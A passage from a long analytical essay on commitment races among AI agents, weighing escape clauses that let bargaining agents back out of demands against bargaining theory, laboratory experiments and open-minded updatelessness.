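Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, had already ruled this out by drawing awards at random from a distribution that the bargainers could not influence. Disputes were still much rarer without arbitration, when a disagreement left the bargainers with nothing. According to Kritikos, the rates were 11.2 percent without arbitration and 33.8 percent with it. Ashenfelter and colleagues also found fewer disputes when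 the award was harder to predict, which they linked to the bargainers' dislike of risk. An unpredictable settlement might therefore make agents less tempted to rely on an escape clause, but only if they dislike risk too.

In a third version of the student experiment, the arbitrator had to pick one side's final offer. Only 14 percent of negotiations ended in dispute, and the arbitrators always chose the offer closer to an even split. An escape clause could copy this rule by settling a clash in favor of whichever agent had demanded less. The evidence for the rule is mixed, because Ashenfelter and colleagues found at least as many disputes under it as under ordinary arbitration. The clause would also restrain demands only to the extent that agents expected to clash, and an agent that expects to commit first has little reason to moderate its demand.

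The worked example also assumes that agents care only about their own share. People often don't bargain that way, even when they can bind themselves irrevocably. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split, and the other could commit in advance to a minimum they would accept. If the talks failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a selfish responder should have demanded 10. Responders instead committed to about half, and when proposers could commit at the same time, both sides settled on an even split. Almost no money was lost in the late rounds, even though nobody had an escape clause.

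Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. AI agents that shared these attitudes might have little need for an escape clause. But an even split is an obvious standard of fairness for two people dividing 12 euros. Kokotajlo's two AIs also cared about fairness, and they went to war because they had defined it differently.

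## How much bargaining power does an exit cost?

The escape clauses in the last few examples released the agent without penalty. Economists have mostly studied bargainers who can always back down but face a penalty for doing so, such as a lost deposit, a lost election or a damaged reputation. A larger penalty makes opponents take a demand more seriously, but also makes a clash harder to get out of.

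### Why it helps to be unable to concede

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considers negotiations in which many different deals would leave both sides better off than no deal. Either side could always give a little more, and both know it. A side concedes only because it thinks the other won't. Schelling concludes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

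Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer can go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. At any higher price, the buyer would now gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or refuse to sell.

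If the penalty were only $1,000, the seller could hold out for $18,900, because the buyer would pay that plus the penalty and still come out $100 ahead.

Who collects the penalty also matters. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would collect nothing from a sale at that price, so it would do better to accept the offer. A penalty therefore binds the buyer only if the seller can't easily bargain with whoever would receive it. The buyer could make such bargaining harder by betting with many people at once, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

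Schelling also anticipated the main complaint about escape clauses. Union leaders who want a wage of $2, and expect an offer of $1.60, may stir up their members until the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2. If the talks then widen to include fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage, the leaders have what Schelling calls an "out", because they can accept a lower wage without visibly retreating. The employer knows this, so the leaders' commitment is weaker as soon as the out becomes available.

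The essay also gives an example of a blind clash. Two people bargain by letter and each is bound on signing, so they may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives.

### What a given price can defend

Suppose two agents have each demanded 60 from a pie of 100. Either may yield and take 40, minus an exit price *c*. Yielding to a locked opponent is worthwhile only if *c* is below 40, as with the deposit described earlier, so a higher price leaves the agent without a usable exit.

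Now suppose the opponent has not committed yet and can see both the agent's demand and its exit price. It could settle for 40, but if *c* is 10, it can lock in a demand for 89 instead. The agent can then take 11, pay 10 and keep 1, which is better than nothing. An opponent that moves second can take almost 100 − *c* in this way, so it prefers to settle for 40 only if *c* is at least 60. With a flat exit price of *c*, the agent can therefore defend a demand for at most *c*. Likewise, in the house example, a saving of up to $5,000 could have been defended with a $5,000 penalty.

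The exit price, then, must be at least *D* to protect a demand for *D*. But if a locked opponent has demanded the same amount, the agent can get out of the clash only if the price is below 100 − *D*. A price can meet both conditions only if *D* is below 50, and two demands below 50 don't clash. When equal demands do clash, any price low enough for the agent to escape a locked opponent is therefore too low to deter an opponent, which can count on the agent using the exit.

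Making the penalty proportional to the concession does not solve this. Suppose the agent loses one extra point for every point it concedes. If an opponent commits to demanding 41 points instead of 40, the agent ends up with 58 points instead of 60, and it will accept that to avoid losing everything. The opponent can keep raising its demand to just under 70.

If neither agent is locked and both have an exit price below 40, each wants the other to be the one that pays. This is Chicken again, like the earlier choice of whether to carry a clause at all. Suppose that they decide at the same moment, and that if both yield, they split the pie evenly and both pay. The table shows the balanced outcome, in which neither can gain by yielding more or less often:

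| Exit price | Chance that each agent yields | Chance of impasse | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% | 48 |
| 10 | 60% | 16% | 36 |
| 20 | 40% | 36% | 24 |
| 30 | 20% | 64% | 12 |
| 40 or more | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Once two agents have clashed, even a modest exit price often makes them lose the whole pie. At a price of 20, this happens in more than a third of clashes, even though both agents would rather yield than lose everything.

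### Helping an opponent to retreat

Backing down often damages a bargainer's reputation, and an opponent can sometimes reduce that damage. Schelling observes that a concession moves a bargainer closer to the other side's position and may also expose the earlier commitment as a fraud, so that nobody believes the next one. A bargainer who has to concede therefore needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original commitment that the other side finds convincing.

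The other side can supply a committed party with an excuse to back down. If a union has committed itself to raises in line with "productivity", the employer can show that the word has several meanings and that a smaller raise satisfies one of them. The employer must then avoid claiming victory, because if it announced that the union had caved in, the excuse would no longer work and the union would not concede.

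Lowering an agent's exit price can benefit both sides. Suppose an agent that has demanded 60 out of 100 faces an exit price of 50, most of it damage to its reputation. If its opponent is also locked into demanding 60, the agent holds firm and both get nothing. If the opponent can offer an interpretation of the agent's commitment that cuts the exit price to 10, the agent yields and nets 30, while the opponent gets its 60.

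But an opponent that thinks of the excuse before it commits has less reason to respect the demand. Schelling notes that a bargainer can also use this kind of argument to undo an opponent's commitment against the opponent's interests. A commitment to a principle such as "cost-of-living increases" is easier to hold than a commitment to an arbitrary number, because the principle explains the demand. It is hard to explain why a union would strike for $2.07 but not for $2.02. But a principle also gives the other side more to reinterpret, which makes the commitment especially open to such arguments.

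### When both sides know the price

Formal models put numbers on the advantage of a higher exit price. In Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two players announce demands at the same time and can later revoke them at a cost. If the demands clash, the Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome, taking into account what each player would pay for retreating. The model has one equilibrium, and a player's share in it rises with the cost of each further step back. If a player pays *k* points for every point it gives up and its opponent pays *m*, and both care only about points, the player's share of the pie works out as

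$$\frac{1+k}{2+k+m}$$

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, removes the further bargaining. After a clash, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered, and if both stick, they get nothing. This allows a range of outcomes. The player's share can be anything between

$$\frac{k}{1+k+m} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+k}{1+k+m}$$

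The next table applies both formulas to an agent whose opponent pays 3 points for every point it concedes:

| Agent's price per point conceded | Agent's share, Muthoo | Agent's share, Dutta |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 20 | 0 to 25 |
| 1 | 33 | 20 to 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 43 to 57 |
| 10 | 73 | 71 to 79 |

If an agent that used to lose 3 points by using its exit reduces that loss to almost zero, its share falls from 50 to 20 in Muthoo's model. In Dutta's model, even its best outcome is 25, well below its previous worst. The agent gives up a large share for a safeguard that neither player uses in these equilibria. Both players know how much each would lose by backing down, so they can work out who would yield. They then make demands that add up to exactly 100, so neither has to back down and no points are lost.

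An agent loses bargaining power when it faces a smaller penalty for exiting than its opponent does. If both agents faced almost no penalty, Muthoo's formula would give each of them 50 again. Dutta's would allow nearly any split, so neither agent would be at a disadvantage, but they would have less to guide them to an agreement.

In these models, a firm agent also has a reason not to demand everything. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points, each faces a penalty of one point for every point it concedes, and A demands 80. B could accept 20, but it does better by demanding 50, which makes the demands overlap by 30. If B then gave in, it would get 20 minus a penalty of 30, a net loss of 10, so it won't. If A gives in, it gets 50 minus a penalty of 30, a net gain of 20, so it will. A's demand is so high that B's penalty for giving in would exceed what B would get, which makes B's demand credible.

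As the penalties for conceding rise for both agents, Dutta's range narrows to a single split, proportional to the penalties. An agent whose penalty is twice its opponent's gets two thirds. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) extends the analysis to talks that can go on indefinitely. "Familiar" bargainers, who don't stay on a course when both would prefer another, agree at once. In other equilibria, the players first make incompatible demands and agree only after a delay and a concession that incurs the penalty.

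### What people do when they can bind themselves

People often choose a cheap exit even when an expensive one would serve them better. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) reports an experiment in which one person proposed how to divide a sum of money and another could accept or reject the offer. Before the proposal, the responder announced the least they would accept and chose what they would pay if they later took less. A responder who announces a minimum of 5 and sets a price of 2 for taking less still gains by accepting 3, so the proposer has little reason to offer 5. Fewer than 40 percent of responders chose a price high enough to make their minimum fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

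Chen and colleagues concluded that a wish to leave more room for a deal, in case the proposer was firm too, was unlikely to explain the others' choices. They based this on a further version of the experiment, in which responders knew the least that the proposer would accept. Responders who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose a price that was too low.

When people have no exit, they gain from commitment, but much less than the models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students play 16 rounds of bargaining over 12 euros, each time with a new partner. In theory, a responder who alone could commit should have earned 10 euros. By the last round, such responders earned an estimated 5.90 euros, about 2.30 more than the 3.60 earned by responders who could not commit. Agreement was also about 21 percentage points more likely with commitment. For bargainers with a similar sense of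 fairness, the table above probably overstates how much bargaining power a cheap exit would take away.

Other experiments find that commitment helps bargainers, at least in some settings. *That's my final offer! Bargaining behavior with costly delay and credible commitment* (Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt, 2014) found that proposers could use commitment to earn more, particularly when one person had to bargain with several others who might hold out. In a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, participants could bargain through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. The delegate helped whichever side sent one, much as Schelling's union leaders gain from having angry members.

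The evidence on failed negotiations is less clear. One theory predicts that agreement becomes less likely if one side commits while each side's costs are private. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) tested this with people negotiating over a public good, and the effect lost statistical significance once the analysis allowed for motives other than money.

### When the price is uncertain

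Impasse becomes possible again in the models when bargainers are unsure how large the penalty for backing down will be. Crawford showed this in 1982 in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, which gave the first formal model of Schelling's argument. In the simplified version that Dutta analyzes, neither player knows its own penalty when it makes its demand. With probability *q*, the penalty exceeds the value of everything being divided, so backing down is never worthwhile. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. Each player then learns its own penalty, but not the other's, and decides whether to yield. If both yield, they settle halfway between their demands.

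Suppose that *q* is one in five and the opponent asks for 50. An agent that also asks for 50 gets 50. If it asks for 60 and turns out to be stuck, it gets 60 from a free opponent and nothing from a stuck one, for an average of 48. If it turns out to be free, it yields and gets 50 from a stuck opponent and 55 from a free one, for an average of 54. Asking for 60 therefore averages 52.8 overall, so the even split is not stable. An exit without a penalty encourages the larger demand because the agent can ask for more and retreat if it turns out not to be bound.

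In one equilibrium of this game, both players demand 60, and they lose the pie if both are stuck, which happens one time in 25. For other values of *q*, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 50(1 + *q*) and the chance of impasse is *q*². If *q* is 0.9, both demand 95 and they lose everything 81 percent of the time. Dutta proves that whenever *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

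*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, a 2008 paper by Ellingsen and Miettinen, models bargaining in which trying to commit slightly reduces a player's payoff and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the player demands. According to Dutta, the result is even more extreme, with both players demanding the entire pie. A more moderate demand would not make a player's own commitment more likely to hold or the opponent's more likely to fail. An escape clause that released agents at random, regardless of their demands, would create similar incentives.

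The outlook improves if the players learn each other's penalties for backing down after making their demands but before deciding whether to yield. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, studies this case and argues that it is common in politics, where opinion polls and rallies soon show which leader would suffer more by retreating. If the penalty can take any value from zero to more than the whole pie, is the same for both players, and is observed by each with a slight error, then no equilibrium ends in impasse. When demands are incompatible, the opponent of the player that asked for more has less to gain by conceding. Either the player that asked for more backs down, or the penalty is so high that neither does. Each player therefore wants to make the smaller demand, so incompatible demands can't be an equilibrium.

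The result needs the slight error, because in one of Dutta's examples impasse returns when the players see the price perfectly. If the two prices are independent, the result requires high prices to be likely enough.

Commitments can also wear off with time, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), where they lapse at random moments and a bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. Both bargainers start with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses, and then they agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. If both agents' demands expire quickly, neither loses much bargaining power to the safeguard, though both still bear any losses from waiting.

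However, weak commitments are not always safer. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some amount. Under majority rule, the group always avoids waste. If everyone must agree, it can avoid waste only if it is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind.

### When firmness is uncertain

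An agent may know its own exit price, *c*, but not whether its opponent is locked, meaning unable to back down. Suppose that both have demanded 60 and that an opponent with an exit will use it if the agent holds firm. If *r* is the chance that the opponent is locked, holding firm is worth 60(1 − *r*) and yielding is worth 40 − *c*. The agent holds firm only if *r* is below one third when exit is free, but below two thirds when the exit price is 20. At the higher price, the agent may therefore hold firm even when its opponent is more likely than not to be locked.

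Flexible opponents have a reason to look as if they cannot back down. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model bargainers who may be facing someone who will never change a demand. Ordinary bargainers imitate these obstinate ones, and each waits for the other to give in. Asking for less can strengthen a bargainer's position, because it makes the opponent more willing to give in at the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested the theory in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types. Participants imitated them, but the size of the effects differed from the theory's predictions in important ways.

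An agent can also use uncertainty to protect its exit. For example, it could demand 60 and draw its exit price from a lottery with publicly known odds, with a 60 percent chance of no exit and a 40 percent chance of being able to exit by paying 10. An opponent that sees the demand but not the result of the draw could lock in 89. This would succeed only 40 percent of the time, for an average of less than 36, so the opponent does better to settle for 40. The agent therefore gets its 60 if the opponent waits to see its demand, and if both lock in demands for 60 without seeing each other's, it can still escape 40 percent of the time. A fixed exit price that the opponent could see would not achieve both.

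The protection is partial, since two agents using this lottery would still have no way out of 36 percent of their blind clashes. It also depends on keeping the result secret until the opponent has chosen its demand. An agent that draws "no exit" would benefit from proving it at once, because the opponent would then certainly settle. But if such agents reveal their draws, opponents will conclude that any agent that stays silent has an easy exit. The lottery therefore works only if agents are unable to reveal their draws early.

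## Can an opponent trigger the clause on purpose?

An opponent can't influence the result of a secret lottery, but it may be able to influence what an agent understands. This matters for any escape clause that releases an agent when it discovers that it has overlooked something. Macé and colleagues developed the most detailed clause of this kind, open-minded updatelessness. An agent that follows it drops a plan it would not have chosen if, at the outset, it had been able to conceive of everything it can conceive of now.

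### Revising the starting point

An updateless agent chooses its plan using its prior, the probabilities it assigned to different possibilities before observing anything. A prior can only cover possibilities the agent has thought of. Macé and colleagues give the example of someone who discovers a crucial rule of a board game halfway through playing. Until then, the player has never considered whether the rule exists, which is different from being unsure about it.

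The usual way of learning from evidence only moves probability among the possibilities on the agent's list, so a possibility missing from the list stays at zero. To consider it, the agent needs a new prior that covers a longer list.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This makes it consistent, but the plan may no longer make sense, for example if the newly discovered rule forbids the next move. An open-minded agent works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the outset if it had thought of the new possibility. Among the plans that fit what it has already done, it switches to the one that is best by that revised prior.

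An agent could also prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". In the discussion of the proposal, one critic argued that an agent aware that its model is imperfect should be more cautious from the start. The reply was that a reserve could prevent some rash commitments, but that when a specific surprise arrives, the agent must still decide whether to judge its plan by the old prior or a new one.

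### Alice and the predictor

The main example is a game of Chicken with the same payoffs as before (0 for getting one's way, −1 for yielding and −10 for a crash). Alice, a driver, faces a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond to either move. At the start, Alice knows only of normal predictors, which choose whatever is best for them given her plan. She therefore plans never to swerve and expects the predictor to swerve.

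Instead, the predictor drives straight. Nothing Alice has thought of explains this, and she realizes that some predictors may be "crazy", meaning that they drive straight whatever she plans to do. The term also covers predictors that drive straight by mistake or because they misread her. Macé and colleagues think a more realistic case would be an opponent that has committed itself because of an idea of fairness the agent has never considered, as happened to Kokotajlo's two AIs.

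Alice now asks what probability, *p*, she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. As in the earlier calculation, she does better to swerve if *p* is above one in ten. If she decides that *p* should have been one half, for example, keeping to her plan is worth −5, so she swerves.

Alice is updateless, so she does not use the predictor's move as evidence about which kind she is facing. If she decides that *p* should have been 5 percent, she keeps driving straight, because never swerving is worth −0.5 by her revised prior. She does this even though only a crazy predictor would drive straight at someone with her plan, and they crash. So an opponent can't release her just by putting her in danger. It has to show her something new that changes her prior enough.

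A normal predictor can trigger the clause on purpose. If it foresees that Alice's revised prior will put *p* above one in ten, it drives straight, which makes her think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. She gets −1, but she would have got 0 against the same opponent if she had been certain to keep to her original plan.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best strategy can make the agent aware of something new, after which the plans the agent considers best do worse against that adversary than the plans it considered best before. Alice is exploitable in this sense whenever her revised *p* is above one in ten.

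### Why no rule is always both optimal and unexploitable

Alice's release costs her 1 against each normal predictor and saves her 9 against each crazy one. If 20 percent of predictors are crazy, she loses 0.8 on average to the normal ones and saves 1.8 on the crazy ones, so she comes out ahead by 1. The table compares her average payoffs under her two possible plans with what she could get if she were able to tell the two kinds of predictor apart:

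| Share of crazy predictors | Never swerve | Swerve for any predictor that drives straight | Swerve only for crazy predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | −0.5 |

She can't observe the information in the last column, because in either case she sees only a car driving straight at her. She therefore has to respond the same way to both kinds of predictor.

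Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-mindedness. Under the "ex-ante optimal" version, an agent always adopts the plan that is best by its revised prior, even if an opponent triggered the revision on purpose. Under the "unexploitable" version, the agent does the same unless the change would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a plan it found acceptable before the discovery.

In Alice's case, the only plan that normal predictors can't exploit is never to swerve. But when *p* is above one in ten, that plan is not the best by her revised prior, so no plan satisfies both requirements. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can cause a discovery that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favor. The change hurts the agent in the cases where the adversary caused it, but helps on average across all the cases the agent might have faced.

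Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version, and the table supports this as long as *p* is fixed. If half of all predictors are crazy, Alice loses 4 points on average with the unexploitable version, just to stop normal predictors from gaining an advantage. The argument is weaker if her willingness to yield affects how many opponents refuse to swerve.

### A race to shape awareness

Kokotajlo raised this problem in the discussion under the proposal. Suppose every agent follows the plan its revised prior recommends. An agent can then influence the others by committing to something "crazy" that they had not expected. Once they learn of it, they revise their priors, decide they should have planned for such opponents, and give in. Agents that foresee this will race to make crazy commitments, which recreates the original commitment race.

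Kokotajlo accepted that a revised prior may be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, because behavior that an agent has already considered does not change its prior. An opponent can therefore use each kind of surprise only once. But Kokotajlo was sure that this did not solve the whole problem, and wanted to see how much of it was solved.

The reply was that this kind of exploitation leaves the agent no worse off than full awareness would have. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. An agent that responds to ordinary evidence can give others a reason to threaten it, but an open-minded agent only gives them a reason to tell it things it would have wanted to know at the outset.

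Kokotajlo still objected that someone who gives in to threats will attract threats, and may end up wishing they had never been born. He thought it little comfort that they would have chosen to give in if they had known from the start that the threats were coming. The defenders answered that Alice would have chosen to swerve knowing only that crazy predictors were possible, not that she would meet one. They also asked whether Kokotajlo thought an agent should never swerve, however common crazy opponents were.

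That last challenge is hard to answer, because refusing to yield in a world full of crazy opponents means crashing most of the time. But the defense assumes that the agent's revised prior is correct, and an opponent can make it wrong in several ways.

One way to trigger the clause is to pass for an opponent that would never have swerved. Suppose that 5 percent of opponents would drive straight whatever Alice did, and that another 15 percent have removed their steering wheels because they expected her to yield. If she treats all 20 percent as crazy, she yields and gets −1. But if she were known never to swerve, the 15 percent would have kept their steering wheels and swerved, and she would get −0.5 on average. The rule gives the right answer if Alice counts as crazy only the opponents whose behavior doesn't depend on her plan, but the others have an incentive to hide that theirs does.

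Opponents can also be selective about what they reveal. Suppose that 20 percent of opponents really are crazy, but that anyone who sees Alice yield will press her later, lowering her payoff by another 2. If she knew both facts, she would hold firm, because never swerving gives her −2 and yielding gives her −3. An opponent can get her to yield by telling her only about the crazy opponents. She would have wanted to know that fact, but acting on it without knowing the other leaves her worse off than if she had known neither.

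The result also depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to new possibilities. One simple principle is to give equal weight to every kind of opponent it knows of, but then an opponent could trigger the clause just by inventing a new way to be stubborn. Under this principle, Alice would give crazy predictors a probability of one half as soon as she thought of them. Even if she already knew of eight other kinds of opponent, the new kind would get one ninth, which is still enough to make her yield.

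Macé and colleagues call that principle unrealistic. They suggest that Alice could instead estimate how often the evolutionary processes that shape her opponents would produce a crazy one. Inventing a new kind of stubbornness would not change that estimate. Reverse Bayesianism, another idea from philosophy, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics add that a discovery can give an agent reason to reconsider the old possibilities. Macé and colleagues leave open which principles an agent should use, although the safety of the release depends on that choice.

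Open-minded agents might also decide to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues list three circumstances in which this could happen: open-mindedness takes more computing power, the agent expects it to produce beliefs or preferences that it does not currently endorse, or other agents treat closed-minded agents better. For example, a closed-minded plan is easier for others to simulate, which can make it a more effective commitment. In a commitment race, that gives an agent a reason to drop the escape clause early.

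### Why an agent would want to learn at all

Learning may make an agent exploitable, but *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) explains why choosing a plan and never revisiting it is also dangerous. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a formal account of how an updateless agent chooses.

Demski starts from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 after tails. An updateless agent pays after tails because planning to pay was worthwhile before the toss. In Demski's version, Omega comes back every week and asks again based on the same toss. The updateless agent keeps paying every week forever, because it still counts what it would have gained if the coin had landed heads.

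In Demski's other example, an agent's prior gave a 50 percent chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents for *not* being updateless. The agent can see that it lives on Earth, but it still refuses to pay Omega if the lizards' rewards would have been larger, because its plan has to be good on average across both worlds. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of world, but a broad prior includes strange possibilities like this one, which keep influencing an updateless agent after it has seen that they are false.

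In a negotiation, such an agent might hold out for 60 and lose everything to impress a type of opponent that doesn't exist. Its prior gives it a reason for this, but Demski argues that the reason is only as good as the prior. People don't know exactly which prior to use, and would want an AI acting for them to find out instead of compromising between a good one and a disastrous one. Demski thinks the same reasoning applies to any agent that is still working out what its prior should be.

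*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a reason to think the problem is worse for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to make them coherent. A plan based on them will be "basically arbitrary", and a commitment race encourages agents to choose their plans at that stage.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which an agent settles on a plan through bargaining among the possibilities in its prior. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times. If the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails, as in the Nash bargaining solution, it pays twice and then stops. A similar rule could limit how much Alice gives up against crazy predictors to impress normal ones. Demski says the idea is hand-wavy and needs proper development.

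An agent still faces a trade-off between learning and resisting influence, because any information that can change what it does is useful to whoever controls that information. The blindfolded driver, for example, escapes pressure only by giving up the chance to avoid a crash.

An agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent can influence it too. Otherwise, the agent has made the decision in advance, and waiting hasn't helped.

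Defenders of updatelessness point out that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to anything it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. But the earlier self must decide what to respond to before it knows who will supply the information. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and two of them can still end up in conflict.

Demski and colleagues suggest how an agent might decide when to use evidence and when to ignore it. In their version of counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased, and Omega demonstrates a few tosses before the one that counts. If the agent loses that toss, Omega asks it for $10. If it wins, Omega gives it $100, but only if Omega predicts that it would have paid after losing. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular demonstrations, the agent should use them to estimate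 the bias and pay only if the chance of losing is below 10 in 11. If Omega instead considers what the agent would do across all the demonstrations it might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay regardless.

The agent should therefore respond freely to information when doing so doesn't affect how others treat the agent in other circumstances. Demski and colleagues have not worked out how to build this principle into an agent with limited computing power. But in Chicken, Alice would follow it by yielding to opponents that would have driven straight anyway and holding firm against those that are driving straight because she might yield.

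### Yielding only to those who did not expect it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* makes an exception, on the same principle, for opponents that bound themselves to an ultimatum before learning of the exception. If Alice could apply this exception perfectly, she would get the payoffs in the last column of the table.

Nobody should be able to trigger the escape clause on purpose, because it doesn't apply to an opponent that commits expecting the agent to yield. According to the post, this holds at least in the first round of negotiation, which may be the only one.

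Three days before its update about the exception, the post gave its solution a 75 percent chance of working. The solution relied on each side making a moderate demand because it could not count on the other to give way. Once sensible agents adopt the exception, an opponent that locks in a demand for 90 without thinking about how others will respond gets 90 from every such agent that asked for 10 or less or was willing to fall back to 10, while an opponent that makes the same demand after careful thought gets nothing. The exception therefore rewards agents for committing in ignorance, the behavior that makes commitment races dangerous.

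This could become common without anyone planning it. Suppose developers copy whichever agents have done well in past negotiations, without asking why. Agents that happened to lock in large demands early would multiply, although none of them foresaw the exception. If their share rose from 5 percent to 50 percent, Alice's average would fall from −0.05 to −0.5. She would still be right to keep the exception, since both of her other plans would do worse, but agents like her would have made such opponents more common by adopting it.

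### What the agent would have to check

To use the exception, an agent has to establish why its opponent committed to its demand. Proving when the opponent committed is not enough, because the opponent may have predicted the exception beforehand. Proving what code the opponent is running is not enough either, because the code may not show what its designer was thinking.

The designer matters because someone who foresaw the exception could build a simple agent that knows nothing about it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that more intelligent beings usually create the simple agents that make ultimatums, and that the negotiation is really with those beings. An agent facing such an ultimatum would then have to trace its opponent's history back to whoever chose to make it inflexible. A commenter on the post noted that hiding this history can backfire, because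 if most inflexible agents come from unfair designers who concealed their involvement, others will become suspicious of all inflexible agents and refuse to yield to any of them.

An opponent may also have got the idea without studying this particular agent. The post has been public since April 2025, so an AI that learned from text on the internet may have read about the exception. Even an AI that hadn't read about it could guess that a sensible agent would rather take a small share than nothing from an opponent that can't back down. Such an AI would find it very hard to prove that this guess played no part in its decision.

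Even an imperfect check can discourage impostors. Suppose an opponent would get 50 by negotiating normally, but considers locking in a demand for 60 and pretending it did so blindly. If the agent refuses to yield whenever it catches an impostor, the trick is worthwhile only if it works more than five times in six. For a demand of 90, it has to work more than five times in nine. A check that catches half of all impostors would deter even a demand for nearly the whole pie, as long as opponents know how often it catches them. If normal negotiation would give the opponent only 40, the check would have to catch about 60 percent.

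Greater intelligence may not make an agent more reliable at telling an honest blunder from a disguised strategy, because the opponents who disguise their motives may be getting smarter too. Similarly, a smarter player of the board game Go finds it easier to beat a given opponent, but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

The check can also fail when an opponent that did lock itself in blindly has no way to prove it. If the agent then refuses to yield, both get nothing. When the evidence is inconclusive, the agent has to rely on an estimate like Alice's. Suppose that it can't distinguish blind opponents from impostors, and that impostors would have split the pie evenly if they had expected it to hold firm. Yielding gets it 40 from every opponent that has locked in 60, while a policy of holding firm gets it 50 from the would-be impostors and nothing from the rest. It should then yield if more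 than one in five of these opponents are blind, although the impostors will also get 60.

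## Will others refuse to deal with an agent that can back out?

Others who can't trigger an agent's escape clause can still refuse to deal with the agent because of it. An adversary facing a demand for 60 out of 100 may refuse to negotiate because it expects the agent to back down eventually and hopes for better terms. A partner may go elsewhere or do without rather than rely on the agent's promise, because the agent could withdraw it.

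An adversary usually loses something by holding out. Suppose it can settle today for 40 out of a pie of 100, or hold out for a month while a fifth of the pie goes to waste. If the agent folds at the end of the month, the adversary gets 60 percent of what is left, or 48. Otherwise, it settles for 40 percent of what is left, or 32. On average, the adversary therefore gains by holding out only if the agent is more likely than not to fold. If the delay destroyed a third of the pie, the adversary would gain nothing by waiting, even if the agent were certain to fold.

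A partner may still deal with an agent that can back out, depending on how likely the agent is to do so and what other offers the partner has. Suppose the agent promises the partner something worth 50, and the partner must first spend 20 on preparations. If the agent backs out with probability *e*, relying on the promise is worth 50(1 − *e*) − 20 on average. A partner with no other offer will rely on the promise if *e* is below 60 percent, while one with another offer worth 15 will do so only if *e* is below 30 percent.

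### Exits from threats and exits from promises

Who should receive any payment for using the exit depends on whether the agent is withdrawing a promise or a threat. The recipient of a promise wants the agent never to use the exit. But if the agent pays the recipient 50 whenever it withdraws the promise, the recipient does as well as if the agent had delivered, and has no reason to refuse the deal. The target of a threat wants the agent to use the exit, so paying the target when the agent withdraws would only give the target more reason to hold out. That payment should go to someone the target can't easily bargain with, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer's bet.

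By demanding 60, an agent threatens to leave its opponent with nothing unless the opponent accepts 40. It also promises not to ask for more if the opponent accepts. An escape clause can undermine this promise by accident. For example, an agent that revises its demand whenever it thinks of something new might discover a reason to ask for 70 just after its opponent agrees to take 40. An opponent that foresees this has less reason to agree. The agent can avoid the problem with a clause that can only lower its demand and that lapses once the opponent accepts.

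A clause like that lets an agent back out of its threats but not its promises. This works only if others can verify what the clause covers and are willing to treat threats and promises differently. It also fails when the same commitment is a threat to one party and a promise to another. For example, if an agent commits to retaliating against anyone who attacks its ally, a clause that lets it back out of the threat to the attacker also lets it back out of the promise to the ally.

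### Offers that expire

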